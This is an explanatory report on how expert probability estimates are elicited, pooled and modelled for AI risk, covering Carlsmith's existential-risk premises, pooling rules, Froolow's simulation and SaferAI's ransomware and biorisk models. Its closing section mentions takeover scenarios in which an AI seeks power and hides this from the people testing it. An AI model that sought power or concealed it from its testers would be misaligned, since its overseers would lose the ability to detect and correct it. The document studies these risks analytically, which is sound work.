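| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Soares | 69% | 77% |

If we start from Carlsmith's six-premise total and end at Soares's three-premise total, the same method attributes about 5% of the gap to structure and 95% to the probabilities. But both versions are chains in which catastrophe requires every premise to be true. Soares objected to that structure because he thought survival was the outcome that required many things to go right, and neither he nor Carlsmith gave their own probabilities for a model of that kind. The 5% therefore shows that merging premises made little difference for these two men, but not how much they disagreed about the default outcome.

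For everyone else, at least half of the grid is missing. Lifland criticised the structure but gave estimates only for the six premises. Nanda gave no probability for a warning shot, and the published table lacks the alignment and catastrophe dates needed to run the reviewers' views through Froolow's model. Carlsmith's premises also don't translate directly into Barrett and Baum's tree. The tree requires an AI that repeatedly improves itself, which Carlsmith's argument doesn't require, and it has a separate node for whether an AI corrects its own goals.

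Even a full grid could mix disagreement about the model's structure with disagreement about what its terms mean. Soares judged the three premises using his own concept of dangerous AI instead of Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. He suspected that this had moved some of their disagreement from the last premise to the one about alignment.

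## How should conflicting expert numbers be combined in one model?

Carlsmith's twelve public reviewers gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. To use all of their answers, a modeller has to combine them into one number or distribution, and four reasonable methods give results between about 1% and 17%.

| Method | All twelve | Without the two lowest totals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the stated totals | 16.8% | 20.1% |
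| Median of the stated totals | 2.75% | 6.25% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Median answer at each premise, multiplied | 8.9% | 12.0% |

These are new calculations from the published answers, with each bound taken as an exact value. Soares's "more than 77%" counts as 77%, and the computer scientist's "less than 0.001%" counts as 0.001%.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of twelve odds is the twelfth root of their product, which we then convert back into a probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with a simpler case, in which one expert gives 1% and another 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 3.2%, and the plain average is 5.5%.

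Soares and Kokotajlo contribute about 70% of the arithmetic mean in the first row. The geometric mean depends much more on the lowest answers, and removing Thorstad's and the computer scientist's raises it almost sixfold. If Thorstad had said 0.002% instead of 0.00002%, the geometric mean would rise from 1.3% to 1.9%, but the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

The last row comes from this product:

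0.70 × 0.80 × 0.575 × 0.65 × 0.50 × 0.85 ≈ 0.089

The calculation leaves out Soares's 95% estimate for alignment difficulty because he didn't assume strong incentives when he gave it. Including his estimate makes the product 10.1%.

### Pooling the premises or multiplying first

Suppose two experts estimate the probabilities of two steps, which a model then multiplies. One expert gives both steps 90%, and the other gives both 10%. If we run the model once for each expert, we get 81% and 1%, which average 41%. If we average their estimates at each step before multiplying, we get 50% × 50% = 25%.

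The results differ because whoever assigns a high probability to the first step also assigns one to the second. Averaging the two totals keeps this link, but pooling each step separately loses it, just as judging each step separately did in the example with two kinds of world.

The same thing happens with Carlsmith's reviewers. Nine of them gave probabilities for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities and then averaging the products gives 11.2%, while averaging the probabilities for each premise and then multiplying gives 5.6%. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for almost every premise, so their products are high, but averaging at each premise mixes their probabilities with those of more doubtful reviewers.

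With medians, pooling the answers to each premise first gives a higher result: multiplying the six median answers gives 8.9%, while the median of the reviewers' stated totals is 2.75%. Several reviewers reached a low total mainly because they gave a low answer on one premise, but the premise differed between them. It was timelines for Wallace, high-impact failures for the anonymous software engineer and alignment difficulty for Garfinkel. The median for each premise doesn't depend on how low the lowest answers are, so multiplying the medians leaves out the strong doubts that produced these low totals.

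Running the model once per expert keeps each person's view intact, but it requires a full set of answers from everyone. Pooling the experts' numbers at each node can include Wallace, who left one premise blank, or a neuroscientist who knows about only one node. It also lets a modeller give each expert more weight on their own subject. Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, would be another option, but nobody gave these reviewers such questions.

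### The Analytica model

The MTAIR team built both options into its 2023 version of Carlsmith's argument. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive page with a slider for each of the six premises. The software multiplies the user's answers and can show the result beside the reviewers' results. It can also use the median of all the reviewers.

The article gives 9.15% as the median among the reviewers, but the median of their totals is 2.75% using the totals they stated and 3.5% using the products of their answers. The published figure is much closer to the product of the median answers at each premise, which is 8.9% with all twelve reviewers, and 9.1% if we leave out Levinstein, whose review appeared last, and include Soares's answer on alignment. Neither is exactly 9.15%, so we can't be sure how the team calculated it. But a reader could easily think that half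 of the reviewers put the risk above 9.15%, when only four of the twelve did.

The team also wanted to represent how widely the reviewers disagreed. It did so with meta-uncertainty, a probability distribution over the probability itself. For each premise, the software fits a logit-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

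The log odds can be any number, but p stays between 0 and 1. The software sets μ so that the median of the distribution equals the reviewers' median answer, and takes the variance, σ², from the spread of the reviewers' log odds. A Monte Carlo simulation then turns the six distributions into a distribution of totals.

One unusual answer can change this fit substantially. Among the ten people who answered the alignment premise on Carlsmith's terms, the log odds have a standard deviation of 2.5, which falls to 1.05 without Thorstad's answer of 0.1%. Because a bell curve is symmetric, his low answer also stretches the upper end. A curve centred on the median of 57.5% with the larger spread implies that a tenth of experts would say more than 97%, although the highest of the ten answers was 80%.

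The simulated totals are meant to show the variation in expert opinion. About half are below 1%, about a tenth are above 15% (or 17%, in another passage of the same article), and a twentieth are above 27%. Only four of the twelve actual reviewers gave a total below 1%, while three gave 30% or more. The simulation has too few high totals partly because it draws the probability of each of the six premises independently. A total like Kokotajlo's requires six high draws, which is rare when each draw may come from a different part of the range of opinion.

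A user can also apply this spread to their own answers, although it is strange to be uncertain about your own degree of belief. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests interpreting a wide distribution as a sign that new information could easily change the answer. To make a decision, the user can replace the distribution with its mean.

### Weights and outside views

Users can give each reviewer a different weight, and decide how much Carlsmith's argument should count compared with "outside views". An outside view sets aside the steps of an argument and considers how similar claims have fared. The team listed five:

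- A new, more intelligent "species" might displace humans, as humans have displaced other animals.
- Past predictions of human extinction have often been wrong, partly because people act on warnings.
- It would be surprising if this century happened to be the most important in history, though very fast economic growth makes it unusual.
- Long-range forecasts based on abstract ideas have a mixed record.
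- People often overestimate how much a new technology will change the world.

The user rates how strongly these considerations support a catastrophe, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe). The outside view always has a weight of 1, so giving Carlsmith's model a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. With a plain weighted average, for example, 9% from Carlsmith's model and 1% from the outside view would combine to 7%, compared with 5% under equal weights. Participants in a later workshop preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default setting did.

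This is a sensible way to include the general distrust of arguments for AI risk that many superforecasters expressed. But the ratings and weights are further judgements, probably harder to make than the original six. The first consideration is also an argument that Carlsmith's reviewers already knew, so some of its effect may be counted twice.

### A headline figure of 1.6%

Froolow, who later modelled whether alignment research would succeed before a catastrophe, treated uncertain answers as distributions in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). Froolow entered it in an essay contest the FTX Future Fund ran to find arguments that would change its probabilities. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence, and said that lowering this to 3% would be a major change.

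Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The survey omitted Carlsmith's premise about timelines because the contest assumed that the technology would arrive. It added a premise about misuse because the fund was asking only about AI that nobody controls. The averages below are geometric means of the odds.

| Assuming the earlier steps | All 42 | Experts |
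|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately sets AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
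| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Froolow attributed almost all of the gap between the experts and the full group to disempowerment. But on the logarithmic scale used earlier for pairs of reviewers, disempowerment accounts for 62% of the gap, and the question about deliberate misuse accounts for another 22%.

Froolow then simulated 5,000 "synthetic" experts. For each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% from the table.

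A few very low answers drive this result, because a synthetic expert needs only one very low draw to have a very low total. If four draws are 60% and one is 10%, the total is at most 1.3%, whatever the last draw is. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, with a smaller chance that it is much higher than people think, and recommended spending more on finding out which kind of world it is.

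The pattern also appeared in the experts' answers and in those of Carlsmith's reviewers. It disappeared when Froolow replaced the survey with tiny variations around Carlsmith's own numbers, as expected if wide disagreement was causing it. But the exact figure was sensitive to extreme answers. Removing the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

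Froolow acknowledged that the method was "incredibly brittle" if the parameters were correlated. Multiplying each real respondent's own six answers gives products with a mean of 17.3% and a geometric mean of 2.3%, compared with 9.65% and 1.6% for the synthetic experts. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, but mixing people's answers seems to have cut the mean nearly in half. Froolow thought the smaller change in the geometric mean was tolerable for quantities that were uncertain by a factor of ten.

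### Why more uncertainty seems to make the world safer

Knowing less about AI does not make us safer. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why the low headline figure makes it seem that way.

Take a two-step model in which both steps have a 50% probability, so the total is 25%. Now suppose we are unsure about each probability, which is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the total has four equally likely values:

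1%, 9%, 9%, 81%

The median has fallen from 25% to 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 12.5%. But the mean is still 25%. This follows from the definition of covariance:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x,y)

Here x and y are the two uncertain probabilities, and E means the average over their possible values. The covariance, cov(x,y), is positive if x and y tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. If they are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however spread out they are. If the two probabilities always match, their product is either 1% or 81%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%. The covariance is then 0.16, or 16 percentage points, which accounts for the whole increase.

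Froolow didn't need 5,000 simulations to find the mean, because multiplying the plain averages of the six sets of answers gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. Most of the drop from about 9.7% to 1.6% comes from summarising the results with a geometric mean.

The MTAIR team found the same thing when it started with Carlsmith's own answers and gradually increased the meta-uncertainty. The median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell because the software holds each premise's median fixed, not its mean. For a premise above 50%, widening the distribution pulls the mean down towards 50%, and four of Carlsmith's six answers are above 50%.

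The apparent effect of uncertainty also reverses if the model lists what must go right. Suppose humanity survives only if two conditions hold, each with a probability of 50%, so the risk is 75%. If each probability is instead independently equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the median risk rises to 91%, so more uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous, but the mean risk is still 75%. This reversal requires a different model structure, such as the one Soares preferred, and merely renaming Carlsmith's premises would not produce it.

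Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when many estimates suggest there should be plenty. The effect is real in that case because the chance that we are alone depends on how the possible numbers of civilisations are spread out, not only on their average. If a coin toss decided whether there would be 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone. For AI, we want the probability of catastrophe, and if we are uncertain about that probability, we can use the average of its possible values.

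Froolow's own results illustrate this. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability of catastrophe, so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

Froolow replied that the essay was mainly about the distribution, and that any single average hides useful information. In one analogy, a homebuyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and the others a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because the right precautions differ between the two cases.

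That is good advice if the distribution describes real differences between possible worlds. But many distributions have the same average. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. Each would suggest a different policy, and a survey that asks for single probabilities doesn't show which one a respondent has in mind. Someone who thinks survival depends on a coin toss in 2040 will answer 50%, and so will someone who thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible but can't tell which. Only the second person has a reason to fund research into how hard alignment is.

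### The case for each pooling rule

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, which is clearly right when exactly one of several models is true and we can't tell which. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 1% or 99%, the overall risk is 50%. The plain average also preserves any probability the experts agree on, while geometric pooling can change it. Suppose two experts both give catastrophe 10%, but one gives moderate harm 80% and no harm 10%, and the other reverses those two. If we pool all three outcomes geometrically and rescale the results to add up to 100%, catastrophe gets 15%. It gets 10% if we pool only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe".

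A participant in an online debate about these rules compared a certain payment of 10 with a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability. Two experts put that probability at 10% and 0.1%. The plain average is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so we should take it. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5. If the second expert had said 0.0000001%, the geometric mean would have fallen to about 0.001%, and one person's extreme answer would have dominated the result. That seems a serious fault when some extreme answers may come from a misread question, as the computer scientist's may have.

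Defenders of the geometric mean see this sensitivity as an advantage. If an expert has good reasons for saying 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the pooled answer should reflect them, but a plain average with somebody else's 10% hardly changes. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether experts update on new evidence before or after we pool their answers, provided they agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose the experts who said 1% and 10% learn something four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The plain average is 18.9% if we pool their answers before updating and 17.3% if we pool them after. It avoids this inconsistency only if we also give more weight to the expert who thought the new evidence more likely.

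There is some evidence that the geometric mean of the odds predicts better than the plain average or the median. It beat both when Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. A check of about 850 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found the same order among the three rules, although the differences were modest. Those questions had many forecasters and soon had answers. It is hard to know how well these results apply to twelve reviewers, two of whom gave almost no chance to an event that nobody can yet check.

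The median protects best against a misread question or a typing error. Good Judgment used it for the superforecasters. But it doesn't reflect how far away the other answers are. If Soares and Kokotajlo had each said 10%, the median of the twelve reviewers would still be 2.75%.

For deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, the plain average of the experts' total probabilities has the strongest case, because expected loss is proportional to probability. This average treats each expert's view as a possible account of the world and preserves the links between that expert's answers. But equal weighting is still a choice, and the result depends heavily on whom the organisers invited. The geometric mean may well do better at predicting the answers to questions like those on Metaculus.

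Some decisions require us to delay pooling even longer. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. Their estimates imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Averaging the probabilities first gives an expected lifetime of only about 20 years, and using the geometric mean of the odds gives about 96. When the final quantity isn't proportional to the probability, we should calculate it for each expert before averaging.

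No rule that uses only the probabilities can work in every case. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. A player with the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. All three pooling rules would give 50%, because they can't account for each player having seen a different card. Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, shared much of their evidence, including his report, so their twelve answers carry less information than twelve independent ones would.

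## How do newer models of AI-enabled cyber and biological harm use expert estimates?

Carlsmith's reviewers were judging events that might be decades away, so nobody can check their answers, and no pooling rule can make up for that. Since 2025, researchers have used similar methods on narrower harms, mainly cybercrime and human-caused epidemics. Companies already pay ransoms to hackers, and scientists can test how much an AI system helps someone in a laboratory, so there is data for some of the nodes in these models.

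Most of the cyber work comes from SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. Jackson and colleagues describe its method as one of two main proposals for modelling AI-enabled risks, alongside using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. SaferAI first estimates the yearly harm without AI, mostly from records. It then asks experts how much the harm would grow if attackers had an AI that could pass a given test. Murray and colleagues would prefer to calculate the risk directly from an AI's measured abilities, but nobody has the data to do that yet.

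### From a benchmark to one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the idea on a single node. In their scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large company's systems, installs malicious software and steals data or money. The node was the probability that the group makes and installs the software, assuming the emails have worked. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

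The team chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI could solve and estimated the group's chance of success.

Nine experts attended the two-hour online workshop, in two groups. For each task they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it. Two people left halfway through, and the team excluded two others who had misread the question, so the figures for the three hardest tasks come from five people.

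The experts thought the AI systems available in early 2025 would raise the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that an AI able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so such an AI would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real attacks, which involve many connected problems.

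The published answers to the fourth task show how the discussion affected this split:

| | Private estimates | After discussion | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 52% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% | 34% | 33% |

Within each group, people's estimates moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points (calculated for this report from the published answers). If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen near agreement on either 58% or 33%. Keeping the second estimate private, as IDEA does, doesn't help much when everyone in the group has heard the same argument.

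The experts also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were making different assumptions when they answered. So even a question about a single step of a cyberattack had some of the same wording problems as Carlsmith's premises.

### One ransomware scenario without AI

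*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine complete models of risks ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by powerful states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

One model covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who rent ransomware from its developers. They copy a company's data, encrypt the originals and demand money.

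To count these groups, the team started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware, and assumed that 200 of them were ten-person groups. It then estimated that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% get in by the method in the scenario:

200 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.29 ≈ 9, which the team rounded to 10

Even the part of the model that comes "from data" contains a lot of judgement. The 29% comes from an industry survey, but the 200 is an assumption. The sources gave different figures for the share of attackers who both copy and encrypt data, and the team used 40% because it was the most directly usable. Using 70%, as the team did for its upper bound, would raise the total risk by three-quarters.

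For the number of attempts, the team compared two methods. The time an attack takes suggested that one group could manage about 150 a year, while figures on past attacks suggested 350. It settled on 200. It then estimated a probability for each step of the attack, such as getting into the network, finding valuable data and encrypting it, and these multiply to 6.4%. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, on average $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly total is:

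10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. The team acknowledged that a reviewer who sees a finished model may stay too close to its numbers.

The team could also check its result against recorded ransom payments. In the model, each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year. If everyone in the business earned about as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total roughly $600 million, while the recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. This is a fairly weak test, since several errors could cancel out, but Carlsmith's premises have no recorded total to compare with.

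### What the experts added

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion online. The experts considered each of the model's ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 questions per person in each of the two rounds. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

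The team linked each factor to either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that an AI has to find, exploit or repair. Some of these links are weak. For example, the team linked the size of the ransom to Cybench, while noting that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The experts disagreed much more about counts and costs than about probabilities, and their disagreement on counts and costs grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. This may partly be because a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of criminals can keep rising. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

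Murray and colleagues combined the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and repeating this many times. Unlike Froolow's synthetic experts, this method keeps each expert's answers together. Fixing the AI's ability also removes one common cause of the factors, since a better AI helps at many steps, but other common causes remain. For example, a badly defended company is an easier target at every stage.

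The team also assumed that no safeguards limit attackers' use of the AI and that defenders don't respond. If safeguards stopped half of the attackers, roughly half of the added risk would disappear.

### From one scenario to nine

Nine models would need thousands of estimates, so the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. The team gave Claude five personas, such as a specialist in a particular area of security, and asked each for estimates in a single round. One human expert then checked for implausible values.

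The team also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario and published its estimates in detail. The table compares the baseline with those estimates for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for an AI that could solve the hardest tasks the team chose. The success rates, costs and totals for AI are new calculations based on the most likely value of each factor.

| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
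|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Expected damage per success | $0.82m | $0.91m | $0.95m |
| Yearly total | about $100m | about $260m | about $600m |

The total rises almost sixfold from the first column to the last, although each factor roughly doubles at most. On a logarithmic scale, the higher success rate accounts for nearly half of the increase and the larger number of groups for about a third. Murray and colleagues used essentially the same method on all nine models and found that no single factor was the main cause of the increase across them.

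Multiplying most likely values gives only a rough comparison. The team's full simulation gives a most likely total of $103 million for the AI of October 2025, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. This total is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their similarity doesn't show that AI added nothing. The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the baseline is a simple product.

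In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it reduced it. The language model's written reasons suggested that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But part of the reduction comes from how the language model gave its ranges. For counts and costs, the simulation calculates the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

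average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

As an invented example, suppose the baseline for some factor has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 0 to 40, with an average of 13.3. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8. The risk then appears to drop by about a fifth, although the most likely value hasn't changed.

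### How close the language models came to human experts

On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its counts and costs were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the factors. For example, halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage cuts the total to an eighth. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

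The language model also sometimes gave a lower risk estimate for a more capable AI. That makes no sense as the question was worded, since each AI could also solve all the easier tasks. But the human experts saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates. Some participants in the earlier workshop said they felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new task.

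In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated both of SaferAI's elicitations with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the first elicitation, GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 13. The two human groups differed from each other by almost 17 points. Closeness to group A isn't evidence of accuracy, because group B may have been right.

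In the ransomware study, both language models estimated ransoms well below the human experts' figures, and Lorenz and Fritz found out why. The information sheet listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount they pay ($550,000). The question was about the amount, given that a victim pays, but four of the five personas on each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. The risk model multiplies by the payment rate separately, so it would have counted that rate twice and reduced the expected ransom to about $50,000. With a clearer question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

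The disagreement was only about wording, and a second run settled it. Reconvening a human panel to do the same could take months. Testing questions on a language model before sending them to experts seems useful even if nobody trusts the model's final numbers.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers, by hiding one AI system's benchmark score and asking the models to estimate it from other systems' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other systems' scores. However, their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting what criminals will do with an AI system.

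A modeller who treats agreement among five personas as agreement among five experts will be far too confident. In the ransomware study, personas running on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they were shown a summary of each other's answers. The same persona on two different language models still differed by 4.4 points after that exchange.

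### A dispute over asking for the total

One reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of its work, doubted that the small questions were worth asking. He thought cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if the team described a particular AI system and asked directly for the yearly damage. An expert answering that question can consider that profitable attacks attract more criminals and that companies spend more on defence as their losses mount. The model treats its factors as independent and leaves out both effects.

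The team replied that experts had found narrow questions easier, and that a single broad question would lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. The team also wanted to know which factors produced the risk, so that it could advise people on what to fix.

The reader then objected to the team's remark that narrow questions make it easier to reach a consensus. If experts agree about every narrow question but disagree about the total, the total depends on the structure the team chose, and the experts' disagreement is hidden. The toy example about a race between developers showed that this objection is serious. The team said it would like to ask for totals as well and use them to find out where its models are unrealistic, but that experts' time and fees had prevented this so far.

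### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Their main task was to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. They also estimated how that probability would change if language models reached certain levels of ability, and under different safeguards.

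The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that language models had several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In expected deaths, that is an increase from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

This model has just two nodes, the AI's abilities and the epidemic. The expert's estimate depends on unstated assumptions about everything in between, including how many people would want to cause an epidemic and what would stop them. As with p(doom), two experts could give the same figure but disagree about all of these assumptions.

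A conditional forecast can also differ from the causal effect of AI. A world in which language models match top virologists probably has better AI of other kinds too, and some of the extra risk may come from those. Similarly, if governments adopt strict safety rules mainly when the danger already looks serious, forecasts conditional on those rules will understate their effect. To avoid this, researchers can ask experts to imagine that governments adopt the rules for a reason unrelated to the danger.

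The condition about virology can at least be measured. Leading language models already outperform individual expert virologists on one test of this kind, though matching a top team is harder. Once AI systems meet all the conditions, the experts should adopt the 1.5% as their ordinary forecast, unless they have learned something else in the meantime.

The epidemic itself will provide very little feedback, because a quiet 2028 would barely favour a forecast of 0.3% over one of 1.5%.

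In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial to test how much access to language models helps people with practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts too, so we can't tell how much of this convergence was due to the trial.

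The forecasters also said in advance that they would expect the probability of an outbreak to double if a future version of the trial found that language models made people five times as successful. They evidently think that laboratory skill matters but that other obstacles matter too. Forecasts like this let readers convert a trial's result into a change in estimated risk and judge whether the trial is worth paying for. Carlsmith's reviewers gave no comparable numbers for how new evidence would change their estimates.

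The institute also helped run a forecasting survey for *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

### Thresholds and safety cases

AI companies' safety frameworks typically set a threshold for a dangerous ability and require extra precautions once a system reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure the risk, so nobody can tell whether the precautions reduce it enough. They would like regulators to set limits on expected harm, much as nuclear regulators require the chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. But they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their nine models yet.

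Elicited probabilities could also be used in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues write that a 2024 template for arguing that an AI can't help much with cyberattacks mentions expert opinion and benchmarks as possible evidence but doesn't go into depth.

The workshop on malicious software shows how fragile such evidence could be. Suppose an AI can solve the fourth task, and the company may release it only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the criminals' chance of success. Group B's estimate is 8 points, which would allow release, but group A's is 33, which would not. A safety case that reported only the average would hide that the decision depends on whether security puzzles resemble real attacks. The safety case should give the two estimates separately, with the reasons for each, and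 the company should then try to test this resemblance directly.

### What these models leave open about loss of control

SaferAI's method compares a world with AI to a world without it, so it needs a baseline. Murray and colleagues point out that the method fails even for some kinds of cybercrime. If amateurs never attack a certain type of industrial plant today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying them still gives zero. Experts would have to estimate the number of future attacks from scratch. The same problem arises for an AI that escapes human control, and the team says in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* that it is using a very different, more qualitative approach for that risk.

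The cyber models also assume that the attackers are criminals who want money, and estimate only how much an AI helps them get it. For a loss-of-control scenario, somebody has to estimate whether the AI would seek power and whether it would hide this from the people testing it. A benchmark that measures how well an AI breaks into computers when told to doesn't measure either of these.

A model of AI takeover could still reuse a node from this work, such as the probability that an AI with a certain benchmark score can break into a well-defended company. That would be better than a guess and might narrow the disagreement over high-impact failures or disempowerment. It would not help estimate the probability that alignment is difficult, for which answers ranged from 0.1% to 95%.

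## Did the filled-in models clarify the disagreement?

The widely scattered answers about alignment at least show where people differ, which is one way to clarify a disagreement. A model could also explain why people hold different views or bring those views closer together, but it can locate a disagreement without narrowing it.

Carlsmith's exercises were best at locating disagreements. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave nearly the same overall probability, and only their answers to the individual premises showed that different evidence would change their minds. The superforecasters' answers showed that they disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about what happens after the first trillion dollars of damage. But when people interpreted a premise differently, their answers to it were a partly misleading guide to where they disagreed.

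Comparing answers premise by premise also can't identify a doubt about the argument as a whole. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a common reaction, in which readers find no particular flaw but think that abstract arguments with many steps often fail in unexpected ways. Suppose such a reader cuts Carlsmith's total to a tenth and spreads the cut evenly over the six premises. Each answer then falls by about a third, so 60% becomes 41%. The logarithmic method would attribute a sixth of the gap to each premise, even though the whole gap comes from one doubt about this type of argument.

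The written reviews clarified the disagreement more than the numbers did. Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty makes sense once you have read about his toy car. Carlsmith found few new arguments from the superforecasters and mostly saw them weighing familiar ones differently, which doesn't explain why their weights differed.

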